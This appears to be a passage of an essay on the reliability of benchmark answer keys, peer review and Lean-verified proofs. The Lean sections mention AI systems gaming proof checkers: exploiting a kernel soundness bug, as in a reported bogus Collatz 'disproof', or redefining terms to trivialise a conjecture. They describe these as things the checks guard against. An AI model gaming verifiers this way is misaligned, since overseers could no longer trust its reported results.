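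1. Start from a red neighbour and find the connected block of red and green countries that contains it. Swap red and green throughout the block, and the neighbour becomes green.
2. This frees red unless the block also contains the green neighbour, which would turn red.
3. In that case, the block forms a barrier between the blue neighbour and the yellow one. Swapping blue and yellow on one side of the barrier frees a colour instead.

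Kempe's method works for a country with four neighbours. With five, two neighbours may share a colour, and Kempe then needed two swaps to free that colour for the country. Each swap is safe alone, but the first can break the barrier that makes the second safe. A reader who checked the swaps one at a time would have approved both. In 1890, Percy Heawood published a map on which the two swaps interfere.

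Heawood also showed that Kempe's method proves a weaker theorem, that five colours are enough. The original claim is also true, but nobody proved it until 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to check a large number of cases.

In a 2014 essay, *The Origins and Motivations of Univalent Foundations*, Vladimir Voevodsky, who won a Fields Medal in 2002, described a mistake in a paper he had written in the early 1990s. He lectured on the paper in 1999 and 2000, while Pierre Deligne, another Fields medallist, took notes and checked every step. Only then did Voevodsky discover that a key lemma (a result used as a step towards a larger one) could not be saved as stated. Several groups had studied the paper in seminars and used it in their own work since 1993, and none had noticed the mistake. A weaker and more complicated lemma was enough to replace the original.

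Another of Voevodsky's errors took even longer to settle. In 1998 Carlos Simpson produced a counterexample to a theorem Voevodsky had published with Mikhail Kapranov, but could not say which step of their proof was wrong. Either the proof or the counterexample had to contain a mistake, and Voevodsky continued to believe the proof until 2013. Simpson was in a weaker position than a dissenting expert with a counterexample normally is, because his counterexample was itself hard to check and Voevodsky and Kapranov's reputations gave other mathematicians a reason to side with the proof.

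Voevodsky concluded that mathematicians hardly ever check a technical argument in detail if it comes from a trusted author and resembles arguments they know to be correct. Greiffenhagen's interviewees described much the same habit and called it an efficient use of their time.

### When referees cannot settle the matter

Some proofs are too long for anyone to check with confidence. The Kepler conjecture says that no arrangement of equal spheres fills more of space than the usual way of stacking oranges. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof, completed with Samuel Ferguson's help, that combined hundreds of pages of argument with extensive computer calculations. The *Annals of Mathematics* assigned twelve referees, who gave up after several years. They reported that they were 99% certain of the proof but could not certify all the computer calculations.

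The journal published Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture in 2005, and Hales later led a project that produced a version a computer could check in full. The referees had been right to lean towards accepting the proof. Their 99% certainty was a judgment rather than a measured success rate, since nobody has a hundred comparable proofs on which to test such referees. The proof also received far more scrutiny than any benchmark question gets.

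Experts could not even agree on whether Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture was a proof. The conjecture is that when whole numbers with no common factor satisfy a + b = c, c is rarely much bigger than the product of the different primes that divide a, b or c. For 5 + 27 = 32, the primes are 2, 3 and 5, and their product is 30, slightly less than c. Stated exactly, the conjecture is that for any power greater than 1, c exceeds the product raised to that power in only finitely many cases.

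Mochizuki posted his claimed proof of the abc conjecture in 2012, in four papers of more than 500 pages that introduced a theory of his own. In 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix spent a week with him in Kyoto and concluded that one essential step did not follow. Mochizuki replied that they had misunderstood the theory. In 2021 a journal published the papers after peer review. Mochizuki was its chief editor, though other editors handled the submission. Publication did not persuade the critics.

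Suppose someone writing a benchmark question in 2021 had needed to know whether the conjecture was a theorem. It was one according to the formal record, but many leading number theorists disagreed. A rule of trusting whatever a refereed journal has published would have given a clear answer without settling that disagreement.

Sceptics of a proof can also be wrong. *Deep Disagreement in Mathematics* (2022) discusses Kurt Heegner's 1952 argument that there are exactly nine complex quadratic fields of class number one (a type of number system in which factorisation into primes is unique). Critics found the proof badly written and presumed that it inherited a gap from earlier work known to contain errors. Other mathematicians later proved the result by their own methods. One of them, Harold Stark, then re-examined Heegner's proof and reported in 1969 that it had only a very minor gap. A reference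 answer of "nine" would have been correct even while critics doubted the proof.

### Trust through use

If referees miss so much, peer review alone cannot explain why mathematics works as well as it does. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that a proof alone does not make a theorem trustworthy. Mathematicians come to believe a theorem when it holds up as they read the proof, explain it to colleagues, simplify it, generalise it and use the theorem to prove other things.

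Part of the argument is that long proofs are more likely to contain mistakes. If each step of a proof has a 99.9% chance of being right, and the chances are independent, a proof with 1,000 steps has only a 37% chance of containing no mistakes (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). Repeated reading and use can raise confidence well above what one reading would justify. De Millo and colleagues directed the argument against attempts to prove computer programs correct. They thought such proofs would be so long and dull that nobody would read them, so the social process of reading and use would never begin.

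The editors in Greiffenhagen's study largely shared this view. They said that errors usually come to light when someone tries to use a result or prove it another way, and that the original author is often the one who finds them. One interviewee had found a serious mistake in their own paper, which the referee had missed, while checking the final page proofs. Another noticed that a doctoral student's result could not be true. The student had checked every calculation but had relied on a published paper that contained a mistake.

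The second example shows how mathematicians can discover an error by using a result, even when they aren't looking for one. A false theorem has false consequences, and one of them may eventually contradict something a mathematician knows. But someone has to reach that consequence and recognise the contradiction. Until then, use spreads the error. Of the eight incorrect results Lamport counted in Bergman's first 51 reviews, two were wrong because they relied on other papers that Bergman had found to be incorrect. *Some instructive mathematical errors* (2021) describes another error in a refereed journal that misled at least one later author. Specialists also used Voevodsky's lemma for years without noticing its error.

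Use by others is therefore a real but imperfect check on a theorem. A secret benchmark problem lacks this check because nobody teaches it, generalises it or builds on it, so no later result can contradict a wrong answer in the key. Models do attempt the problem, but when a model's answer conflicts with the key, the grader counts that as the model's mistake.

A question's solution may cite theorems that mathematicians have used for decades, but the reference answer also depends on how the author combines them, and usually no one else has used that combination. Publishing a few sample problems helps only a little. The faulty formula in FrontierMath's public Artin problem went unreported for four months because readers had no need to rely on it.

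Additional reviewers can partly make up for a result not having been used in other work. *The role of testimony in mathematics* (2020) notes that many mathematicians will rely on a proof they haven't checked themselves only if several experts have checked it. It argues that this is reasonable because experts with different backgrounds check a proof in different ways. A benchmark would therefore benefit more from a second reviewer who works in another part of the subject, or who solves the problem by another method, than from one who has the same training as the first and reads the same solution.

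### A faulty proof of a true theorem

Mathematicians can give a fairly good reply to worries about error rates by pointing out that a theorem is often true even if its proof is wrong. The four-colour theorem, for example, was true even though an early proof of it was wrong. In *The Existential Risk of Math Errors*, a self-described anecdotal survey, Gwern finds that flawed proofs of true claims seem much more common than false claims. Lamport's count also suggests this, because the reviews of 17 of the 28 faulty papers did not report an incorrect result.

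A theorem with a flawed proof may still be true, partly because mathematicians usually try to prove things they already have reason to believe, based on examples, related theorems or a general sense of how the subject fits together. An error in the proof does not affect those reasons. If a statement is false, a slightly weaker one may be true and still be enough for the results that depend on it, as with Voevodsky's lemma. According to *Accepted proofs* (2023), experts do not worry much about minor mistakes in a proof whose plan is coherent and feasible.

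The reply is much less reassuring for someone who needs one exact number. A benchmark author usually has no strong reason to expect a particular answer before working it out, and a mistake in the solution may lead to any of endlessly many wrong numbers. The author also can't fall back on a weaker result. The theorem that five colours are enough for any planar map is useful even though four are enough, but a grader will reject 5 if the reference answer is 4.

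The chance that a reference answer is right can be split into two parts:

P(answer right) = P(solution sound) + P(solution faulty) × P(answer right anyway)

In Lamport's data, two thirds of the papers had no reported error, and 61% of the faulty ones (17 of 28) had no reported incorrect result. If Bergman caught everything, about 87% of the papers had correct results (67% + 33% × 61%). Suppose that solutions to numerical problems are faulty as often as these papers, but that only 10% of the faulty solutions still lead to the right number. Then only about 70% of the answers are right. The 10% is a guess, and the right figure depends on the kind of fault, since a dropped factor of two nearly always changes the number but a missing justification often doesn't.

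A wrong exact number can be easier to expose than a subtle gap in a general proof. A mathematician can sometimes compute a smaller case and see that the formula fails, whereas no calculation will reveal the gap. But someone has to do this check, and an author who copies a number from a theorem in a refereed paper may assume that the referee did it, when the referee may only have judged that the method looked likely to work.

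### More papers for the same referees

Journal editors interviewed by Greiffenhagen (2023) complained of too many papers and too few referees. To cope, top journals first ask a senior expert for a quick opinion on a paper's importance, and have someone check its correctness only if that opinion is favourable. This saves a lot of time, but it means that exciting results get the most careful checking. Someone writing a benchmark question may need a dull technical formula that appears only in a lesser journal, where several interviewees thought referees did much less to check correctness. One interviewee disagreed, arguing that referees for such journals get fewer requests and so have more time.

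AI has since made papers much easier to produce. On 1 October 2026 arXiv, the preprint server where mathematicians usually post papers before peer review, limited each submitter to two papers a month. Its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, called the limit a stopgap response to AI. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and moderators were seeing more thin papers of narrow scope. Submissions still rose to 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education.

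Those figures cover every subject on the server, including physics and computer science, and do not show how many papers reached mathematics journals. But if a journal's submissions double and its referees have no more time, a paper that once got nine hours will get four and a half, or the editor will have to reject more papers without having them checked.

AI assistance may also make the hours referees spend checking a proof less productive. Referees decide where to look partly based on the author's track record and on signs in the writing, such as a passage that suddenly becomes vague. A language model can write an incorrect passage as fluently as the rest. Editors hold the author chiefly responsible for correctness, because the author knows the work far better than anyone else. This safeguard is weaker if the author relied on a model for the proof and could not have found it, or perhaps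 even followed it, alone.

Benchmark organisers need many of the same specialists who referee papers to review their questions. A question writer who relies on a recent theorem should check the particular case the question needs, preferably by a different method from the paper's. The referee may not have checked that case, and later readers have had little time to find a mistake.

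## What does a computer-checked proof settle, and what does it leave open?

A proof assistant is software that accepts a proof only if every step follows from stated axioms and rules, so it cannot skip a step that looks routine, as a referee may. Thomas Hales set out to have one check his whole proof of the Kepler conjecture after the referees were only 99% certain it was correct.

A computer-checked proof is about as close to certainty as an answer key can get. But the certainty applies only to a formal statement, and someone still has to confirm that the statement matches the question.

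### How a proof assistant works

Most mathematicians who use a proof assistant use Lean. Its library, Mathlib, contains nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions that new proofs can build on (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*).

A Lean theorem has a statement and a proof. This one says that if p and q are both true, then so are q and p:

```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p := ⟨h.2, h.1⟩
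```

Everything before `:=` is the statement. It assumes two claims, p and q, and a proof h of "p and q". Everything after `:=` is the proof term, an object built from things already proved. The first part of h, h.1, proves p, and the second part, h.2, proves q. Combining them in the opposite order proves "q and p".

A fairly small program called the kernel checks the term by working out what each piece proves and comparing that with what the statement requires. The kernel would reject the term ⟨h.1, h.2⟩, because its first piece proves p where the statement requires a proof of q.

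Hardly anyone writes long proofs in this form. People and AI models use commands called tactics, which search for a proof and generate the term. A tactic can be badly written, and a model can find a proof by luck, but neither matters because the kernel checks the finished term.

### What people still have to trust

A checked proof answers a question only if the kernel, axioms, and definitions are right and the formal statement matches the question.

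Kernels have bugs, and the release notes of Lean (2026) describe one, fixed in July, that let a malicious program get a proof of any theorem accepted. According to the developers' account, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the bug had already led to an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers.

The usual protection against kernel bugs is to check a proof with several kernels written by different people, since they are unlikely to share a bug. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that this worked well for years, until AI models became very good at finding bugs. Some people also began to worry that a model asked for a hard proof might exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem. Breitner, who works on Lean, had not seen a model do this unless someone asked it to.

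Breitner's response was con-leche, a kernel that comes with a proof that it never accepts a false theorem. The proof assumes that ordinary set theory is consistent, as mathematicians already do. De Moura (2026) points out in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that the compiler that turns con-leche into a running program could still have bugs. Lean therefore also includes a version written in another programming language, whose compiler is unlikely to have the same bugs.

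The axioms are easier to check. Lean proofs normally rest on three standard ones. An author can add more, including the result they want to prove, or write `sorry`, a placeholder that Lean accepts in place of a proof. But Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, and the list shows whether the proof relies on `sorry`.

That leaves the definitions and the statement, which the kernel can't judge because it has no record of what the author meant.

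### When the formal statement misses the question

Statement fidelity is whether a formal statement says what the original question meant. It can fail in very short statements. Suppose someone wants to express the fact that subtracting 1 from a number and adding it back changes nothing:

```
theorem back_again (n : ℕ) : n - 1 + 1 = n
```

ℕ stands for the natural numbers, which in Lean start at 0. Subtracting one natural number from another must give a natural number, so Lean defines 0 − 1 as 0. When n is 0, the left side is therefore 0 + 1 = 1, and the statement is false. It becomes true if the author replaces ℕ with ℤ, the integers, or adds the condition that n is at least 1.

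A mistake like this often reveals itself, because nobody can prove the statement. But the same convention can make a false claim provable. No number is equal to itself minus one, yet Lean accepts this:

```
theorem strange : ∃ n : ℕ, n - 1 = n := ⟨0, rfl⟩
```

The theorem says that such an n exists, and the proof offers 0.

A theorem can also be true only because its hypotheses contradict each other:

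```
theorem empty_case (n : ℕ) (h₁ : n < 5) (h₂ : n > 7) : n = 1000 := by omega
```

The tactic `omega` derives a contradiction from the hypotheses that a number is below 5 and above 7. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the kernel accepts the proof, even though the theorem applies to no number. The contradiction is easy to see here, but in a real project the two conditions may be inside definitions hundreds of lines apart. A reviewer can check for such contradictions by asking for one example that satisfies all the hypotheses.

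The error in FrontierMath's Artin formula could have gone undetected in a similar way. The formula divided the size of a set that is probably infinite by a finite number. One of Mathlib's standard functions for counting a set's elements returns 0 if the set is infinite, so a formal version could have compiled without an error and given a density of 0.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that does not exclude zero. This version states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when n is at least 3, which is false when a, b and c are all 0. A mathematician who knows Lean would spot this error in two lines of code.

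Some statements are much longer. A formal version of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, needed over 10,000 lines of definitions that Mathlib did not yet have. The company Axiom proved the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions in an AI-generated library, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones. He thought Axiom's success in proving the statement was the best evidence that it was right.

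That is real evidence, but it is better for ruling out missing groups than wrong entries. If a faulty definition left a group off the list, the claim that the list is complete would be false, and nobody could prove it. But the claim would still be true if the list contained an entry that did not belong.

Two correct formal statements can also express different versions of one problem. Paul Erdős conjectured in 1946 that among n points in the plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart is at most n^(1 + C/log log n) for some constant C. The exponent approaches 1 as n grows. *The uniform-constant Erdős unit-distance conjecture is false*, a page on Reservoir, Lean's package index, describes a formal proof that no constant C works, which is the literal negation of the conjecture. A separate Lean challenge requires a proof of the stronger claim that there can be at least n^(1+δ) such pairs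 for some fixed δ above 0. Either result could appear in a headline as "unit distance conjecture disproved in Lean", but the first does not establish the second.

### How often do formal statements miss?

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code. Buzzard estimated on the Xena blog that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with code (13%), the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, in full generality. The main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4, which is an impressive but narrower result.

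OpenAI had not claimed that the code covered the main theorems, so it made no false statement here, but readers who see a paper and a Lean file together could wrongly assume that the file verifies the paper. The 13% also excludes subtler mismatches, where the code states a theorem that resembles the main one but differs from it.

*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, reports that an earlier AI agent tried to prove or disprove 353 formal statements related to Erdős's problems and succeeded with nine, which belonged to seven problems. Only four of the seven were unambiguously settled. For two of the others, the agent had resolved some of the parts or a variant, and the problem itself remained open.

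The seventh, problem 741, uses the term "density", which mathematicians define in several ways. The agent disproved the statement for exact density and proved it for upper density, while the version for lower density is still open. If the problem were used in a benchmark, the reference answer to "is it true?" would be different for each definition.

Three unclear cases out of seven is a high share, but it can't be applied to the whole collection. The collection deliberately included variants and separate parts of problems. An agent is also more likely to prove a statement weaker than the original, so its successes overstate how common such statements are. HLE's difficulty filter concentrated wrong answers for a similar reason.

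### What formalising found in two human proofs

By Hales's count, his Flyspeck project to check the Kepler proof took about 20 work-years and produced about 500,000 lines of proof scripts. Hales reorganised much of the published argument to make it easier to formalise, and in 2010 he and his colleagues published a list of errors in the original. None of the errors overturned the theorem, and the team completed the formal proof in 2014.

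Peter Scholze, one of the two mathematicians who had challenged Mochizuki's proof, asked in December 2020 for a computer check of a theorem he had proved with Dustin Clausen. Much of their new theory depended on the theorem, and he worried that other mathematicians would trust the proof without checking its details. A group led by Johan Commelin took up the challenge, known as the Liquid Tensor Experiment. Software had verified the hard part within six months, according to The Aperiodical, a mathematics news site. The group finished verifying the full theorem in July 2022.

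Scholze reported that the proof was correct apart from small imprecisions. One, which had worried him for a day, was that the argument treated a certain lowest value as always reached, when it may only be approached. The fix was minor, but this was the kind of oversight that had made him ask for a formal check. Commelin also found that a simpler construction could replace one of the deep results in the proof.

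Both proofs were therefore essentially correct, which fits the view that flawed proofs of true theorems are more common than false theorems. But these were famous results by exceptional mathematicians, and an ordinary benchmark solution might be less reliable. Three papers in OpenAI's October release have already been retracted because of a sign error, and none of them came with Lean code.

### FrontierMath Erdős

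In September 2026 Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Erdős, a benchmark that uses Lean in place of an answer key. It contains 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026, covering 65 problems posed or popularised by Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose them from 652 open ones as the most interesting and apparently difficult. To settle a conjecture, a model has to write a Lean proof of it or its negation.

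The formal statements of 50 conjectures came from Formal Conjectures, a public collection maintained by Google DeepMind. Epoch AI used AI to write the other 18, and Bloom reviewed them. In *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Epoch AI acknowledged that errors might remain and said it was seeking further expert review.

The Hadwiger–Nelson problem asks how many colours are needed to colour the plane so that no two points one unit apart have the same colour. The answer is known to be 5, 6 or 7 (unless the usual axioms of mathematics leave it undecided). Since a model could only prove or disprove a claim, the benchmark splits the problem into three conjectures, one for each number.

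A program called Comparator decides whether a submission counts. It starts with a trusted copy of the statement and an untrusted proof, compiles each in isolation, and then checks that:

- the submission proves exactly the trusted statement, with every definition it depends on unchanged;
- the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms;
- the kernel accepts the whole proof when it is replayed from scratch.

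The first check stops a model from redefining a term to make the conjecture trivial. It also saves a lot of reading. For a similar check of a unit distance proof, Reservoir's *erdos-unit-distance-comparator* says readers need to audit only the short file containing the statement, not the proof code.

Epoch AI gave five models one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%). Claude Fable 5, Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved none.

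| Problem | What GPT-6 Astra showed | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Some infinite graphs that Erdős and his colleagues expected to exist do not | $218 | 15 hours |
| 126 | The pairwise sums of any n different whole numbers must involve many different primes, more than any fixed multiple of log n | $247 | 16 hours |

GPT-6 Astra nearly scored three. OpenAI had not yet published the model's prices, so Epoch AI calculated its spending at GPT-5.6 Sol's prices, which turned out to be about half as high. GPT-6 Astra could therefore spend well over $500 on each problem. Epoch AI recalculated the costs and excluded a disproof of problem 1, which had cost $405. The correction is fair but imperfect, because the model had paced its work using an incorrect budget display.

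GPT-6 Astra solved five of the 68 conjectures at least once in further attempts with larger budgets and different set-ups, at a total cost of over $220,000. By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of them, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), many in OpenAI's October release.

These problems have no reference answers that could be wrong, but a misstated conjecture could do similar damage. If a statement failed to exclude zero, for example, a model could "disprove" a famous conjecture in one line. Five models had a chance to find such a loophole in all 68 statements, and the quickest solution in any of Epoch AI's attempts took five hours, which is some evidence that there are no such loopholes. It is weaker evidence against a misstatement that left a conjecture about as hard as the original.

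A score of 3% could also understate the models' ability in mathematics, because a model that found a correct argument but could not write it in Lean within the budget received no credit.

### What it costs to formalise a proof

An OpenAI model's disproof of the unit distance conjecture took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language and 1.2 million lines in Lean. Epoch AI attributes most of that length to one deep result that Mathlib did not contain. The 18-page version could cite the result in a sentence, but the Lean version had to derive it from first principles.

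An Anthropic model wrote a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, a small fraction of the time that Flyspeck needed for a shorter formal proof. *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* (Udinmwen, 2026) compares the result with Andrew Wiles's original paper, which would give about 100,000 lines per page. That comparison is loose because, according to Xena's *FLT* (2026), the model followed a later exposition of the proof and also had to develop a lot of background theory.

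Line counts also depend on who wrote the code. An AI-generated proof about packing spheres in 24 dimensions shrank from about 500,000 lines to 200,000 after pruning.

Even running the check can take more computing power than an expert has. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at the Fermat proof, his computer ran out of memory. He could compile the proof only after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

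The length of a solution to a benchmark question is a poor guide to how much work it takes to formalise. A long calculation that uses only results in Mathlib may be easy to formalise, while a half-page solution that cites one recent theorem may require a separate project to formalise that theorem. The work should decrease as the libraries grow, because each background result has to be formalised only once.

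### How people checked the AI proofs of late 2026

The zeta function encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. The Riemann hypothesis is that all of its zeros, apart from a known "trivial" set, lie on one line in the complex plane. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's model Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, with no conventional paper.

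Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) recorded the checks as they finished. All 175,187 files compiled, the theorem depended only on the three standard axioms, and several independent kernels accepted the proof. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Two tools had confirmed that the theorem was identical to Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis.

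That last check matters because Alpöge had not written the statement. Mathematicians had already added it to Mathlib as part of a project described in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, and experts had vetted it. It is also short enough to read: if s is a zero of the zeta function other than −2, −4, −6 and so on, and is not 1, then its real part is 1/2. Excluding 1 is another precaution against Lean's conventions, since the zeta function has no value at 1 but Lean has to assign it one.

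People have read that statement and the definitions behind it, but nobody has read the whole proof. According to *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026), Alpöge wrote that he had not mastered large parts of it and that a draft in ordinary prose had passed 250,000 pages. The hypothesis is now a theorem, and a benchmark can safely use it as one, but nobody can yet explain from beginning to end why it is true.

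The invariant subspace problem was easier for people to follow. It asks whether every bounded linear operator (a well-behaved rule for transforming vectors) on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space maps some smaller, nonzero closed subspace into itself. On 2 December Anthropic released a counterexample found by Claude, with a paper and a Lean proof. Anthropic's researchers had read and confirmed the argument, but it had not yet been through journal review.

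*GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), an outside check by Go Check Yourself, rebuilt the Lean proof and ran it through three kernels, all of which accepted it. The audit also traced the definitions and found that the theorem was about Hilbert spaces, as it should have been. Mathematicians had known counterexamples in Banach spaces, a broader class, for decades, so a theorem about those would have been correct but not new.

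OpenAI's six papers on exotic four-dimensional spheres, dated 4 December, claim much more than Lean has checked. They present an internal model's counterexamples to the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. According to that conjecture, any smooth space that matches the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously also matches it smoothly. The Lean proof establishes that at least one counterexample exists, which is enough to disprove the conjecture.

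GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that the Lean theorem does not cover the papers' further claim that there are infinitely many such spheres. The Lean proof also uses a different argument from the main paper, which distinguishes the spheres by a method based on Khovanov homology, a tool from knot theory. The Lean proof relies instead on counting monopoles, which are solutions to certain equations from physics.

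Morrison (2026) helped to develop the theory behind the main paper's method. In *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, Morrison was delighted but joked that, without a Lean proof, the main paper's argument might be nonsense. Morrison has started a project to formalise the argument.

A public build report shows that Lean accepted the proof of the single counterexample, so a question writer could ask whether an exotic four-dimensional sphere exists and rely on Lean for the answer, "yes". As of 5 December, *GCY's audit of the claimed smooth 4D Poincaré disproof* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) had inspected the formal statement but not yet rebuilt the proof. If the question were how many such spheres exist, the answer "infinitely many" would still depend on the papers, which specialists were only beginning to examine by that date.

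The unit distance disproof has been checked both in Lean and by mathematicians. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, by Alon, Bloom and colleagues, describes how nine mathematicians worked through the model's argument and published a shorter one that they had verified themselves.

### Questions that Lean cannot settle

Most questions in biology, medicine, law and history have no formal statement. Someone could define "snakefly" and "nectar" in Lean, add an axiom that snakeflies eat nectar, and prove that the HLE answer is correct. The kernel would accept the proof, but the entomologists doubt the axiom. A proof couldn't settle how long a pharmacist may keep an opened ampule either, because that depends on a professional standard and on evidence about contamination.

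Physics falls in between, because Lean can check a calculation within a model but can't establish that the model describes a real material. Writing the spin problem formally would also have exposed its fault, because the author would have had to choose one of the two conventions for the size of a spin.

In mathematics, a formal proof supports a reference answer only if it proves that the answer is correct for the question asked. In the Hadwiger–Nelson problem, the goal is to find the fewest colours needed to colour the plane so that no two points one unit apart share a colour. Mathematicians have long known that seven colours are enough, but nobody has shown that six are too few. A Lean proof that seven are enough would be sound, but an answer key that gave 7 because of it could still be wrong.

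## Can a question be written so that its answer checks itself?

Lean proofs can run to millions of lines because they have to derive everything they use. Some questions need no proof because a short program can check the answer. Question writers can also build a question around a solution they already have, ask about something that hasn't happened yet, or compute the answer twice by unrelated methods. Each of these designs reduces the need to trust one expert's word but has different weaknesses.

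### Answers that a program can test

A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows match in exactly half their positions. Here is one with four rows:

```
1   1   1   1
1  −1   1  −1
1   1  −1  −1
1  −1  −1   1
```

The second and third rows, for example, match at both ends and differ in the middle. The grid has only six pairs of rows, so a reader can check them all in a minute.

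Suppose the question asks for a Hadamard matrix with 668 rows. To check an answer, a program has to compare 222,778 pairs of rows, which takes about 149 million simple comparisons and very little time on a laptop. Finding the matrix is much harder. The number of ways to fill the grid has over 134,000 digits, and from 2005 until 2026 this was the smallest size for which mathematicians expected a matrix to exist but had not found one.

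Computer scientists use the term certificate for data that lets a program confirm an answer quickly. A Hadamard matrix is its own certificate, so the question's author needs a correct test but no reference answer. Storing one matrix as the reference answer would be a mistake, because swapping two of its rows gives another correct answer.

A certificate may show that an object is valid without showing that it is the best possible. For example, if every pair of points in a set is joined by a red or blue line, what is the smallest number of points that forces a triangle with all three sides the same colour?

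Five points are not enough. Arrange them as a pentagon, with red sides and blue diagonals, and none of the ten triangles has a single colour. A program can confirm this at once, but the pentagon shows only that the answer is at least 6. Showing that six points are enough takes an argument:

1. Each point has lines to five others, so at least three of those lines have the same colour, say red.
2. If a red line joins any two of the three points at the other ends, it completes a red triangle.
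3. If no red line joins them, those three points form a blue triangle.

For larger problems of this kind, mathematicians often have a colouring but no proof that a better one is impossible. An author who puts the best known colouring in the answer key is guessing that nobody will improve on it.

A checking program can also reject a correct answer. Epoch AI's *The Smooth Four-Dimensional Poincaré Conjecture* describes a problem from FrontierMath: Open Problems, a benchmark of unsolved mathematics. The task is to disprove the conjecture by finding two knots that form a counterexample. A knot is "slice" if it is the edge of a smooth disc inside a four-dimensional ball. Cutting out a tube around a knot and gluing it back differently produces a new three-dimensional space. If the conjecture were true, two knots that produced the same space this way would either both be slice or both not be, so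 such a pair with only one slice knot would disprove it.

The solver has to supply every step that connects the two spaces and every step in building the first knot's disc. The program follows the steps, then computes five quantities for the second knot that are zero for every slice knot. A nonzero value proves that the knot is not slice. If all five are zero, the program rejects the pair, even though it could still be a genuine counterexample. The program also stops after 30 minutes. Computing time can differ a thousandfold between two drawings of the same knot with the same number of crossings, so a correct pair could fail because of how the solver drew the knot.

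### Questions built backwards from the answer

An author can write a question by starting from its solution. For example, the author might pick 1 and 8, whose squares add up to 65, and ask, "Two positive whole numbers have squares that add up to 65. What is the sum of the numbers?" The answer key then says 9. But 16 + 49 is also 65, so a solver who finds 4 and 7 answers 11 and is marked wrong.

Here the author could have found the second solution by trying every possibility. The author could also ask for the two numbers and accept any pair that passes the test. For bigger puzzles, the author can calculate how likely an unplanned solution is. Suppose an author generates a network of 1,000 people in which each pair has a one-half chance of being friends, secretly picks ten people, makes them all friends with each other, and asks the solver to find the group. The network will contain about 7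 billion other groups of ten mutual friends by chance. If the author picks 30 people instead, the chance of another group that size is only about 1 in 18,000.

A planted answer is safest when a theorem guarantees that it is the only solution. For example, an author who multiplies two large primes knows that no other primes have the same product.

In MirrorCode, a programming benchmark that Epoch AI developed with METR, an AI system has to write a new program that behaves identically to an existing one. It gets the original program's documentation and a copy it can run, but not the source code. If the documentation is vague, the system can try the case on the original. This removes most disputes over what the author meant, because the original's behaviour, including its bugs, is correct by definition. A rewritten program could still pass every test but differ from the original on an untested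 input.

Planting also lets question writers raise the difficulty without making the answer key less reliable. One MirrorCode target has about 16,000 lines of code, and Tom Adamczewski of Epoch AI guesses that an engineer without AI would need several weeks to reproduce it. AI systems have reproduced it, and the same set-up works for programs many times larger.

### Answers that arrive later

A question about a future event has no answer yet, so its author cannot record a wrong one and a model cannot have memorised it. The author writes down what will count as "yes" and waits for the outcome. This extends self-checking questions to subjects such as biology and medicine, where a program can rarely test an answer directly.

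The result that settles a forecasting question can take years to arrive, and the answer can look settled before it is. The team at Dubna saw element 118 decay in 2002 but did not announce the discovery until 2006, so a question on whether anyone would make the element by the end of 2002 would have wrongly closed as "no". If the deadline had been the end of 1999, the Berkeley paper claiming the element would have settled the question as "yes", two years before the paper was retracted. If an experiment takes two years, the model that made the prediction will probably be obsolete when the result arrives.

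People can also disagree about whether an event satisfies a question's wording. On Manifold, a site where people bet on future events, the question *Will an AI make a new breakthrough on the hardest math problems* resolves as "yes" if AI solves a problem of the highest grade in FrontierMath: Open Problems by the end of 2027 and before any human does. The question's creator had to add that problems entering the benchmark later would count too.

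The four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture is a problem of that grade, and OpenAI's model disproved it in December 2026. But the benchmark's version asks for two knots with particular properties, and a proof that an exotic sphere exists doesn't necessarily provide them. If nobody can extract such a pair from the disproof, readers could reasonably disagree about whether AI has solved the benchmark's problem or only the conjecture.

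Experimental results are themselves noisy. Suppose a benchmark asks whether each of 100 drug trials will find a benefit, and half the drugs work. The trials detect a benefit for 80% of the working drugs and wrongly report one for 5% of the rest. A forecaster who knew exactly which drugs work would, on average, correctly predict the trial results for 40 of the 50 working drugs and 47.5 of the other 50, scoring 87.5%.

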